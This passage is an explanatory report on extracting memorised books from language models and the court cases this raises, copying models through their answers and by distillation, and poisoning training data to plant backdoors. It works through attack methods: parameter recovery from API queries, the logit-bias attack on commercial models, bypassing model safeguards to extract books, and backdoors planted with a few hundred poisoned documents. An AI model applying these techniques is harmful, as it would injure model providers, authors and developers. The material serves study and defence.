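A model can also complete a sentence it has never seen. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 from entries written after that data ended. When the model had to continue each passage by 10 tokens, it reproduced 7.5% of the first group and 1.8% of the second, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction can be explained without memorisation. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.02%, and the 0.02% was a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

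They turned this comparison into a test with a known rate of false alarms. The tester computes p for the suspected passage and for N comparable passages that the model never saw, then calculates

(1 + number of unseen passages with an equal or higher p) / (N + 1)

If 4 of 999 unseen passages score as well as the suspected one, the result is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A tester who claims memorisation only at 0.5% or below will wrongly flag at most one unseen passage in 200 as memorised, provided that the suspected passages and the unseen comparison passages are alike.

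The test also exposes badly designed prompts. If a prompt contains the passage and an instruction to repeat it, the model will do equally well on unseen text, so passages from the training data won't stand out. An earlier method searched for a prompt shorter than the text it produced and treated success as proof of memorisation. It worked on a famous quotation by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but Cooper and Swanberg's team got it to work equally well on a remark from the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained.

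### Repetition, model size and longer prompts

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in 2022 that models generated a passage about 1,000 times as often when it appeared ten times in the training data as when it appeared once. Repetition in the training data is one reason famous text is easy to extract. Microsoft's Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, and when Cooper and colleagues tested it on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, the few passages it completed were widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama.

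Larger models usually memorise more. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce most of Coates's book in pieces, while the 8B version could reproduce much less. But this pattern doesn't hold for every work. At a high threshold (p of at least 50%), the much smaller Pythia 12B reproduced more of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B did, although both reproduced less than 0.3% of it.

Longer prompts make extraction easier because they give the model more context for predicting the right continuation. Cooper and colleagues varied the prompt from 25 to 800 tokens. More of each book became extractable as prompts grew, but the gains levelled off, and some passages of Coates's book were not extractable at any prompt length. The only extractable part of a novel published after Llama's training was its copyright notice. A developer who tests only 50-token prompts will miss some memorised text, so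 tests should use prompts at least as long as those an attacker could supply.

### Books recovered from open-weight and commercial models

A model can leak little of its training data on average and still have memorised an entire book. Llama 3.1 70B leaked only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. Cooper and colleagues therefore tested 200 of those books one at a time on 14 open-weight models, starting a new passage every ten characters. The table shows the share of each book covered by extracted passages at three thresholds for p.

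| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

Most models had memorised little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book. Given the opening words of the *Harry Potter* book, it generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole text.

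Commercial models are harder to measure because outsiders don't see the probabilities. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, generated long texts with four of them in August and September 2025 and compared these with the books. They counted only near-exact stretches of at least 100 words, in the book's own order. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

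| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact stretch | Cost of generating the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 produced the text only after the researchers had got past their safeguards, while the other two produced it on request. The researchers also tried twelve other books and, as a check, a novel published in July 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, but most of the other experiments recovered 10% or less. Even a small share can be a lot of text, since 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700 words. The researchers recovered no text from *The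 Duchess War* or the July 2025 novel. These figures don't show how much the models released since then have memorised.

A more dramatic claim is now in doubt. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reported in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books after further training. They prompted the models with detailed summaries of short excerpts, generated 100 texts for each, and counted a word of the book as recovered if it was part of any matching sequence of at least five words.

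In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects that five words are far too few. A summary that mentions a nurse, a night shift and a locked cabinet supplies much of what a model needs to match five words in a row, and the model gets 100 attempts. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no single text matched its excerpt for more than 20 words. Cooper also points out that the study never ran its full procedure on books the models couldn't have seen. GPT-4o scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* even in a control experiment that Liu and colleagues expected to produce almost no extraction.

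Cooper helped to develop the rival measures and so isn't neutral, but Liu and colleagues' breakdown supports the main objection. When they tested books by authors who weren't in the further training data, 76.6% of the recovered words were in matches of five to nine words and only 5.6% in matches of 50 or more. They found few chance matches when they compared the books with unrelated ones, but that comparison can't show how many matches came from the summaries. The long matches are much stronger evidence of memorisation. Some single texts matched a book for more than 460 words, and for GPT-4o, matches of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. The study shows that the models memorised long passages, but not that they memorised 85–90% of a book.

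### Deduplication, output filters and unlearning

Since repetition drives memorisation, developers can start by removing duplicates from the training data. In 2022 Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages about ten times less often. But a program that looks for exact copies will miss a passage with a few changed words, and the model may learn from both versions. Passages from a popular book also appear in reviews, essays and lists of quotations. Removing all of those documents would discard much text that the developer has reason to keep.

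An output filter compares the model's output with a list of protected texts and blocks matches. It is easy to add to an existing service, but a filter that looks for exact matches will let through the most likely continuation in the *Gatsby* example, which differs only slightly from the book. A looser filter will also block legitimate quotations. The filter leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it doesn't help once people can download the model and run it without the filter.

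Training a model to refuse has a similar limit. Liu and colleagues found that the original Llama 3.1 405B reproduced a lot of text from books, while the version trained to follow instructions reproduced very little. Further training on one novelist's books brought back most of the memorised text, so the instruction training had hidden it without removing it.

Unlearning is an attempt to remove the text from the parameters. In one common approach, the developer trains the model to give the passage a lower probability while keeping its other answers the same. If this lowers p from 0.5 to 0.001, the simple test will probably find nothing, but 2,300 attempts would still have a 90% chance of recovering the passage. The developer should compare p with its value for similar text that the model never saw, try longer prompts and near-exact matches, and check whether a little further training brings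 the passage back. Retraining without the text is the surest remedy, but developers can seldom afford it for a large model. Differential privacy limits memorisation during training, though less so for repeated text.

### Whether a model contains copies, according to the courts

Copyright cases may depend on these measurements, because a memorised work could count as a copy. In November 2025, a German and an English court reached opposite conclusions on whether it does, within a week of each other.

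In the German case, GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI in the Munich Regional Court over the lyrics of nine songs. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had used the lyrics for training, and Klos (2025) reports that the decisive question was whether this led to memorisation and reproduction. The evidence came from a simple form of the developer's test, in which ChatGPT was asked for the lyrics of a song by title and its answer was compared with the original. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, the answers contained large parts of the lyrics almost word for word, and the court considered the lyrics too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. It held that storing a work as numerical probabilities is still copying it, and that GEMA didn't have to show where in the model the lyrics were. The court found that both the memorised lyrics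 and the chatbot's answers infringed copyright.

OpenAI appealed, arguing that its models learn statistical relationships and don't store copies that someone could simply retrieve, as Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026) reported in April. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

In the English case, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that any had taken place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about the generated images after Stability agreed to block the relevant prompts, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*. The remaining question was whether Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by offering the model there. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted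 that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but only if it was or contained a copy. She ruled that Stable Diffusion does not "store or reproduce any Copyright Works", as quoted in Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images*.

Getty had not tried to prove otherwise. According to a passage of the judgment quoted by Barry Sookman (2025), it argued that it didn't need to show that the parameters contained a reproduction, only that Stability would have infringed copyright if it had made them in the United Kingdom. The ruling is therefore weak evidence about whether image models memorise pictures, and the 109 near-copies found in 2023 show that Stable Diffusion had memorised some. A High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" (Tobitt, 2025). According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK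 AI copyright questions*, the Court of Appeal hearing is scheduled for November 2026.

In July 2026 the Munich court applied its reasoning to music, ruling for GEMA against Suno, a company whose model generates songs. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages. According to *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026), the court found that the model contained copies because people could extract the original songs from it. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores music inexactly.

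Two US courts have ruled that training a language model can be fair use, a legal exception for some unlicensed copying. Ahmed and colleagues note that the plaintiffs in both cases lacked convincing evidence that the models could reproduce their works. Better evidence could matter in later cases. Cooper published the critique of the 85–90% figure because people involved in lawsuits wanted to cite it.

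Even when memorisation is measured soundly, the relevant figure can differ greatly depending on whether a court asks if a model contains a copy of a book or if anyone could use the model to get one. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code* and used a later novel by the same author to find out how predictable such prose is. By that standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of the book, which bears on the first question. Many of those passages were too improbable for anyone to obtain by sampling. At p = 10⁻²¹, a thousand attempts per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to give a 95% chance of success. On the second question, a user making up to 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to recover 12.3% of the book exactly, or 18.7% allowing for small differences.

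## Copying a model through its answers

Attackers can also use a model's answers to copy it. With enough answers, they can compute some models' parameters and train an imitation of almost any model.

### How close a copy can get

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates several goals that people often group together as "stealing a model". The strictest is an exact copy, with the same parameters. A functionally equivalent copy gives the same answer on every possible input, though its parameters may differ. A high-fidelity copy agrees with the original on most inputs of some kind, such as chest X-rays, including those the original gets wrong. The easiest goal is equal accuracy, where the copy is right as often as the original but may make different mistakes. Equal accuracy is enough for someone who wants a product to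 sell, but someone preparing adversarial examples or a membership test also wants the copy to reproduce the original's mistakes.

An attacker cannot copy most neural networks exactly from their answers alone. Many networks consist of neurons that output max(0, s), where s is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs plus a constant. Doubling such a neuron's weights and constant while halving the weights on its output changes none of the network's answers, so an attacker cannot distinguish the two versions by querying them.

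Even functional equivalence can be infeasible to achieve. Jagielski and colleagues constructed networks that output zero except on a tiny part of the input space. With 30 neurons in a layer and 8-bit pixels, an attacker might need about 256¹⁰ (roughly 10²⁴) queries to find that part. Practical attacks therefore assume that the network isn't built this way.

Chance in training also limits how closely an attacker's imitation can match the original. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained the same network to classify pictures of clothing, which it did with about 90% accuracy. Even when the copies had the original's training data, starting parameters and order of examples, they agreed with it on only 93.7% of test images and about 66% of random inputs.

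### Solving for the parameters

For the two-feature classifier, three queries and some algebra are enough. The attacker knows the type of model but not its parameters, and undoes the logistic function to turn each answer back into a score:

| Input | Answer p | Score, ln(p/(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.378 | −0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.818 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.182 | −1.5 |

At (0, 0) the score equals the constant, −0.5. Raising x₁ to 1 adds 2 to the score, so the first weight is 2. Raising x₂ to 1 subtracts 1, so the second weight is −1.

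If the service rounded its answers to one decimal place, the attacker would see 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2, and calculate weights of about 1.79 and −0.98 and a constant of −0.41. For features spread evenly between 0 and 1, this copy would still choose the same class as the original 98.8% of the time.

Returning only the class would slow the attacker down but not stop them. They could set x₂ to 0 and repeatedly halve the interval of x₁ in which the class changes, which would lead them to x₁ = 0.25. With x₂ set to 1, the same search would lead to x₁ = 0.75. Each search takes about ten queries to locate its point to within a thousandth, and the line through the two points is the boundary between the classes. The attacker couldn't learn the scale of the score from the labels, because doubling all three of the model's parameters would leave every label unchanged.

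A logistic model with d features has d + 1 parameters, so d + 1 queries are enough to copy it when the service returns precise probabilities. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tested such attacks on commercial services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), using models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying a handwritten-digit classifier hosted by Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost $0.07. The number of queries depends on how many parameters the model has, not on the amount of training data, so a copy can cost far less than the original.

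BigML, another service, sold access to decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of questions about their features. Decision trees have no equation to solve, so Tramèr and colleagues used the confidence value in each answer, which often identified the branch that an input had followed. By changing one feature at a time, they could map the whole tree. This took 1,150 queries for a model of credit risk. Both copies matched the originals on every input they tried. Copying a linear model exactly from class labels alone took about 50 times as many queries as solving the equations.

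### Recovering small neural networks

A neuron that outputs max(0, s) leaves a kink in the network's output at the point where s changes sign. Suppose a network has a single hidden neuron and computes

f(x) = 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5)

With x₂ = 0, the output stays at zero until x₁ reaches 0.25 and then rises with a slope of 6. At the same point, the slope in x₂ changes by −3. The attacker can work out the direction of the neuron's weights, (2, −1), from the ratio of 6 to −3, and the constant from the position of the kink. They can't tell whether the weights are (2, −1) with an output weight of 3 or (1, −0.5) with an output weight of 6, but the two networks always give the same answers.

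In a larger network, the attacker searches for kinks along many lines, works out the first layer, removes its effect and starts on the next. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, compared this to breaking a cipher, with the parameters as the secret key. They copied a digit classifier with about 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using roughly 3 million queries. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. But they needed to know the network's layout and be able to send any numbers as inputs and receive the raw output to 64-bit precision.

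Later work has tried to do the same from labels alone. The main obstacle is that max(0, s) and max(0, −s) both have a kink at s = 0, so it is hard to tell on which side a neuron in a deep network is active. A wrong guess spoils the recovery of the layers that follow. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) gave a method whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the network, but its test on trained networks relied on looking inside them to find each neuron's active side.

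Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, found a way to settle the question from measurements the attacker has already made. They copied trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons using only labels. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs, though random inputs don't resemble the images the networks were trained on. For networks with eight hidden layers of 64 neurons, *Normal Alignment* (2026) reports settling the question efficiently where the earlier method would have left 2⁵² combinations to try.

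These networks are still tiny. Commercial language models are vastly larger, accept only tokens as inputs, and contain components that the attacks can't handle.

### The last layer of commercial language models

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues instead started from the output. To choose the next token, a language model first condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, where h is the hidden width. Its last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The hidden width is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, so the scores can't all vary independently.

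Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the hidden width is 2. Three prompts might produce the scores (2, 1, 3), (0, 4, 4) and (5, −1, 4). In each, the third score is the sum of the first two, so all three points lie on a plane. The matrix of scores will have rank 2, meaning it contains only two independent directions, no matter how many prompts the attacker adds.

For a real model, the attacker sends more than h prompts and finds the rank of the resulting matrix. Rounding errors create very small extra directions, so the attacker looks for the sharpest drop in size from one direction to the next. On Pythia 1.4B, a public model with a hidden width of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 directions. The same calculation also recovers W, but multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix.

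OpenAI's service didn't return all the scores. It gave probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose, a setting called logit bias. By raising a few tokens at a time and correcting for the increase, Carlini's team could reconstruct the full list. The attack cost surprisingly little:

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
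|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission in advance and confirmed that the widths were right. At its request, the team didn't publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models. They didn't try to recover those models' last layers, and they deleted the data from the attack. They also warned every service they knew to be vulnerable. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the probabilities alone would not have stopped the attack, because logit bias still reveals the scores with about 15 times as many queries.

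The attack recovers only one layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the next one and no immediate practical use for the result. But it does reveal the hidden width, a clue to the model's total size, which companies had kept secret. The X-ray classifier would leak nothing this way, because it returns only one number per image.

### Distillation

Someone who only wants to match the original's skill can skip the algebra and train a new model (the student) on the answers of the original (the teacher). This is called distillation, and developers also commonly use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

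A teacher's probabilities contain more information than a label. If the teacher gives a photograph 0.90 for "cat", 0.09 for "lynx" and 0.01 for "truck", the student also learns that this cat looks a bit like a lynx. Developers often make the smaller probabilities more prominent by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. With T = 2, the three probabilities become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. A student language model usually trains on the teacher's written answers, including any reasoning the teacher shows. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts.

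Distillation can work with few queries if the copier has plenty of unlabelled data. Jagielski and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.75% accurate, using its 50,000 training images without their labels. Their copy was 87.98% accurate when they queried the classifier on 250 of the images, and 93.29% accurate when they used 4,000 queries.

The same technique leads to disputes when the teacher model's owner has forbidden it. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI's service agreement generally prohibits customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models. Breaking such an agreement is not automatically theft, and the accusations made in 2026 mostly concern breaches that no court has established.

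### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The laboratories allegedly focused on programming, reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic also said that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

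Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies, but it has not published the underlying records. It also has an interest in the matter because it competes with the laboratories and supports limits on chip exports to China, and it presented the campaigns as an argument for those limits.

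Google also reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April memo in which the White House science office accused actors based mostly in China of "industrial-scale" copying.

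In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

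The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the original versions of both DeepSeek models. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, though they don't say so.

The companies' later reports describe larger campaigns and more indirect methods. That same month, Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, including one of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that some laboratories silently passed their own customers' requests to Claude or bought transcripts from resellers. On 30 September, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI found related activity among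 more than 15,000 users and linked a core group to people associated with Moonshot.

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. China's government rejected the American claims and promised "countermeasures" if Washington used them to hold back Chinese developers (Tom's Hardware, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). A US official told Reuters that in private talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments (The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*).

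Critics also point out that the accusers trained their own models on other people's work without asking. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books, and OpenAI faces a dozen copyright cases in New York. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their conduct differed from that of the Chinese companies and received no reply. The comparison is a fair point about the companies' consistency, but it doesn't help establish whether the campaigns happened.

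### How much distillation adds

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central to Chinese AI development, but neither measures what a model gained. The disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a student model learned, because a small set of well-chosen examples may teach it more than millions of routine ones.

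The evidence that the practice is common is stronger. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and official records, and found that distillation from American models had spread from academic research into ordinary industrial use. The Straits Times reports that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips, but that it can preserve selected skills in a smaller model that costs less to run.

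In a controlled experiment on images, Jagielski and colleagues trained the same student with and without the answers of a teacher that had trained on a billion Instagram photographs. They measured how often each model's five best guesses included the right class on ImageNet. The teacher scored 97.2%. The student scored 93.7% when it trained on 1.3 million images with their ordinary labels and 94.3% with the teacher's answers for the same images, which closed about a sixth of the gap between student and teacher.

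The benefit may be much larger for language models, because worked solutions to hard programming problems are scarce and expensive, whereas good labels for photographs already existed. The accused laboratories could publish such a comparison, but they would have to admit to the practice.

### Estimating a provider's exposure

A provider can find out how easy its model is to copy by copying it. Suppose the X-ray company charges $0.50 per image. An employee gathers public chest X-rays, buys answers for them as a customer would, trains a student and measures its agreement with the original on new images. The numbers here are invented:

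| Images sent | Price | Agreement using probabilities | Agreement using labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (trained on public diagnoses) | $0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1,000 | $500 | 89% | 88% |
| 10,000 | $5,000 | 92% | 90% |
| 50,000 | $25,000 | 94% | 93% |

To interpret the 94%, the company retrains its own model from a new random start. If the two versions agree on 95% of images, a student at 94% has almost reached the practical limit. The company should also check the student's accuracy against radiologists' diagnoses.

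The company then compares the price of copying the model with the price of paying radiologists for the same number of diagnoses. If radiologists charge $10 to read an image, 50,000 diagnoses cost $500,000, twenty times what the copier pays. The comparison should also include the cost of obtaining the images, which a large hospital already has but a small start-up may not.

This company has much less reason to worry about exact recovery. Tramèr and colleagues needed about five queries per parameter to copy a small neural network almost perfectly. At that rate, copying a network with 20 million parameters would take 100 million queries and cost $50 million, even if the method worked at that size.

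### Defences and what they cost honest users

*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) reviewed more than 100 papers on model copying and how to prevent it. Most proposed defences alter the model's outputs or monitor its users. Many can be fooled or work only under specific conditions, so a provider should test a defence against an attacker who knows about it.

The simplest defence is to give less detailed answers. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attacks, while rounding to two or three weakened them. Returning probabilities for only the most likely classes may achieve nothing. Jagielski's team found that students trained on the teacher's top five probabilities did about as well as students trained on all 1,000. Returning only labels does more to slow exact recovery, but hospitals may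 need the X-ray classifier's probabilities to decide which patients a radiologist should see first.

Language model providers can block the last-layer attack by removing the logit bias setting, but customers use it to keep answers in a required format. Letting customers list forbidden tokens instead would preserve some of that use. Anthropic now has its models summarise their reasoning, which makes the text less useful for training a student model, but also less useful to honest developers who want to know why an answer went wrong.

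Rate limits make copying slower. If the X-ray company allowed 200 images a day per account, collecting 50,000 answers through one account would take 250 days. With 50 accounts it would take five days, and the campaigns of 2026 allegedly used thousands of accounts. The limit would also affect legitimate customers, since a hospital with 300 X-rays a day would hit it every day. Checking customers' identities makes extra accounts harder to get, but it also delays or excludes some legitimate users. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups because distillers often posed as them.

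Traffic analysis looks for patterns that no single request reveals, such as thousands of similar prompts from accounts with shared payment details. Its main drawback is false alarms. Suppose 2,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 0.5% of the others. It would flag 1,800 distillers and 4,990 honest customers, so automatic bans would mostly affect honest customers. The provider also has to store and examine customers' requests, and sharing them with other companies to trace a campaign puts more private data at risk.

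Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its newer safeguards had cut distillers' data collection by 90–99%. That estimate can't include campaigns the company failed to detect. Anonymous sources cited by IBTimes UK said the restrictions pushed Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI's models, so one provider's defence may move the problem to another. Monitoring also does little against someone who buys transcripts from legitimate users, because those users' traffic looks normal.

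Finally, a provider can alter the answers. Random noise is easy to add, but if it changes with every query, a copier can send the same input 100 times and average the answers, which reduces the noise to a tenth. Noise large enough to remain after averaging will also make the answers less useful to everyone else. Differential privacy doesn't prevent copying either. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a logistic model whose parameters are all zero whatever the training data, which is perfectly private but easy to copy.

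The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends subtly altering answers only for suspected distillers, so that models trained on those answers learn less. It also says that the accused companies already check the quality of the answers they collect in order to detect such measures. An honest customer whom the provider wrongly suspects would get worse answers without knowing it. The X-ray company can't use this method, because it could mean deliberately sending a hospital a wrong diagnosis. It could instead keep its answers accurate and prepare to prove that a suspect product is a copy.

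## Corrupting training data and testing for corruption

A provider poisons a copier's training data when it alters its answers so that the copier's model learns less from them. More often, the poisoner is an outsider and the victim is a developer who collects data from the web, customers or contractors. The outsider doesn't need access to the finished model but has to act before training starts, usually without knowing how the developer will clean the data.

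### Three aims of poisoning

Some attackers corrupt training data to make a model less accurate overall. In 2012, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov did this to support vector machines by following the gradient of the model's error with respect to a training record, much as an evasion attack follows the gradient with respect to an input. Other attackers use targeted poisoning, which aims to change the model's answer on one chosen input without affecting the rest.

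A small classifier shows the difference. It has one feature and puts its boundary halfway between the averages of the two classes. Class 0 contains the values 1, 2 and 3, and class 1 contains 7, 8 and 9. The attacker adds one record labelled class 0:

| Value of the added record | Average of class 0 | Boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | All six records are on the right side |
| 20 | 6.5 | 7.25 | The ordinary record at 7 is now on the wrong side |
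| 7 | 3.25 | 5.625 | An input at 5.5 changes class, but the six original records don't |

A filter that removes extreme values would catch the 20 but not the 7.

The third aim is a backdoor, which changes the model's answer on any input that contains the attacker's trigger. *BadNets*, a 2017 paper by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, popularized the idea with a classifier that mistook stop signs with a special sticker for speed limit signs. Poisoning also has less obvious uses. Owners plant backdoors to mark their models, artists alter pictures to protect them from imitation, and attackers can poison training data to make a model leak other people's records.

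### Why a backdoor may need few records

Suppose the two-feature model has a third feature t, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't:

p = σ(2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 + w·t)

The new weight w starts at 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is (p − y)·t, which is zero for every record without the trigger, so clean records never change w, however many there are. Now take the input (0, 0.5), which has a score of −1 and belongs to class 0. The attacker adds copies of it with the trigger and the label 1. With a step size of 0.5, the first copy raises w by 0.37. After four copies w is 1.23, so the score with the trigger is 0.23 and the model chooses class 1. Four copies are enough whether there are a thousand clean records or a million. (The copies also push on the other parameters, but the clean records push those back.)

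A neural network has no parameter reserved for the trigger, so training on clean data can gradually remove a backdoor. Still, the example suggests why the number of poisoned records might matter more than their share of the data.

### 250 documents at every model size

Earlier studies of language models assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that share is an enormous amount of text, so poisoning seemed to get harder as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed.

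They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much and twice as much text. To each of these eight combinations they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and they repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

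To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 20 means that each token is as hard to predict as a random choice among 20. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed.

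The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the largest. The attack worked equally well on both, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller for the largest model.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues continued the training of Pythia 6.9B with a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended almost entirely on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The attack needed more poisoned samples when many appeared in the same training step, perhaps because the model then took fewer separate steps towards the new behaviour. Similarly, in fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly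 changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

Writing gibberish and switching language are simple behaviours, and these experiments don't show whether complicated ones need more poisoned documents. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had spread the poison through the data. The backdoors planted in pretraining didn't survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

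### Whether poison reaches the training data

A poisoned document can affect a model only if a developer collects it and keeps it. Some datasets list web addresses instead of storing the files, so an attacker can buy an expired address on the list and put something else there. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that this could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M for about $60. That would be about 40,000 of the dataset's roughly 400 million captioned images.

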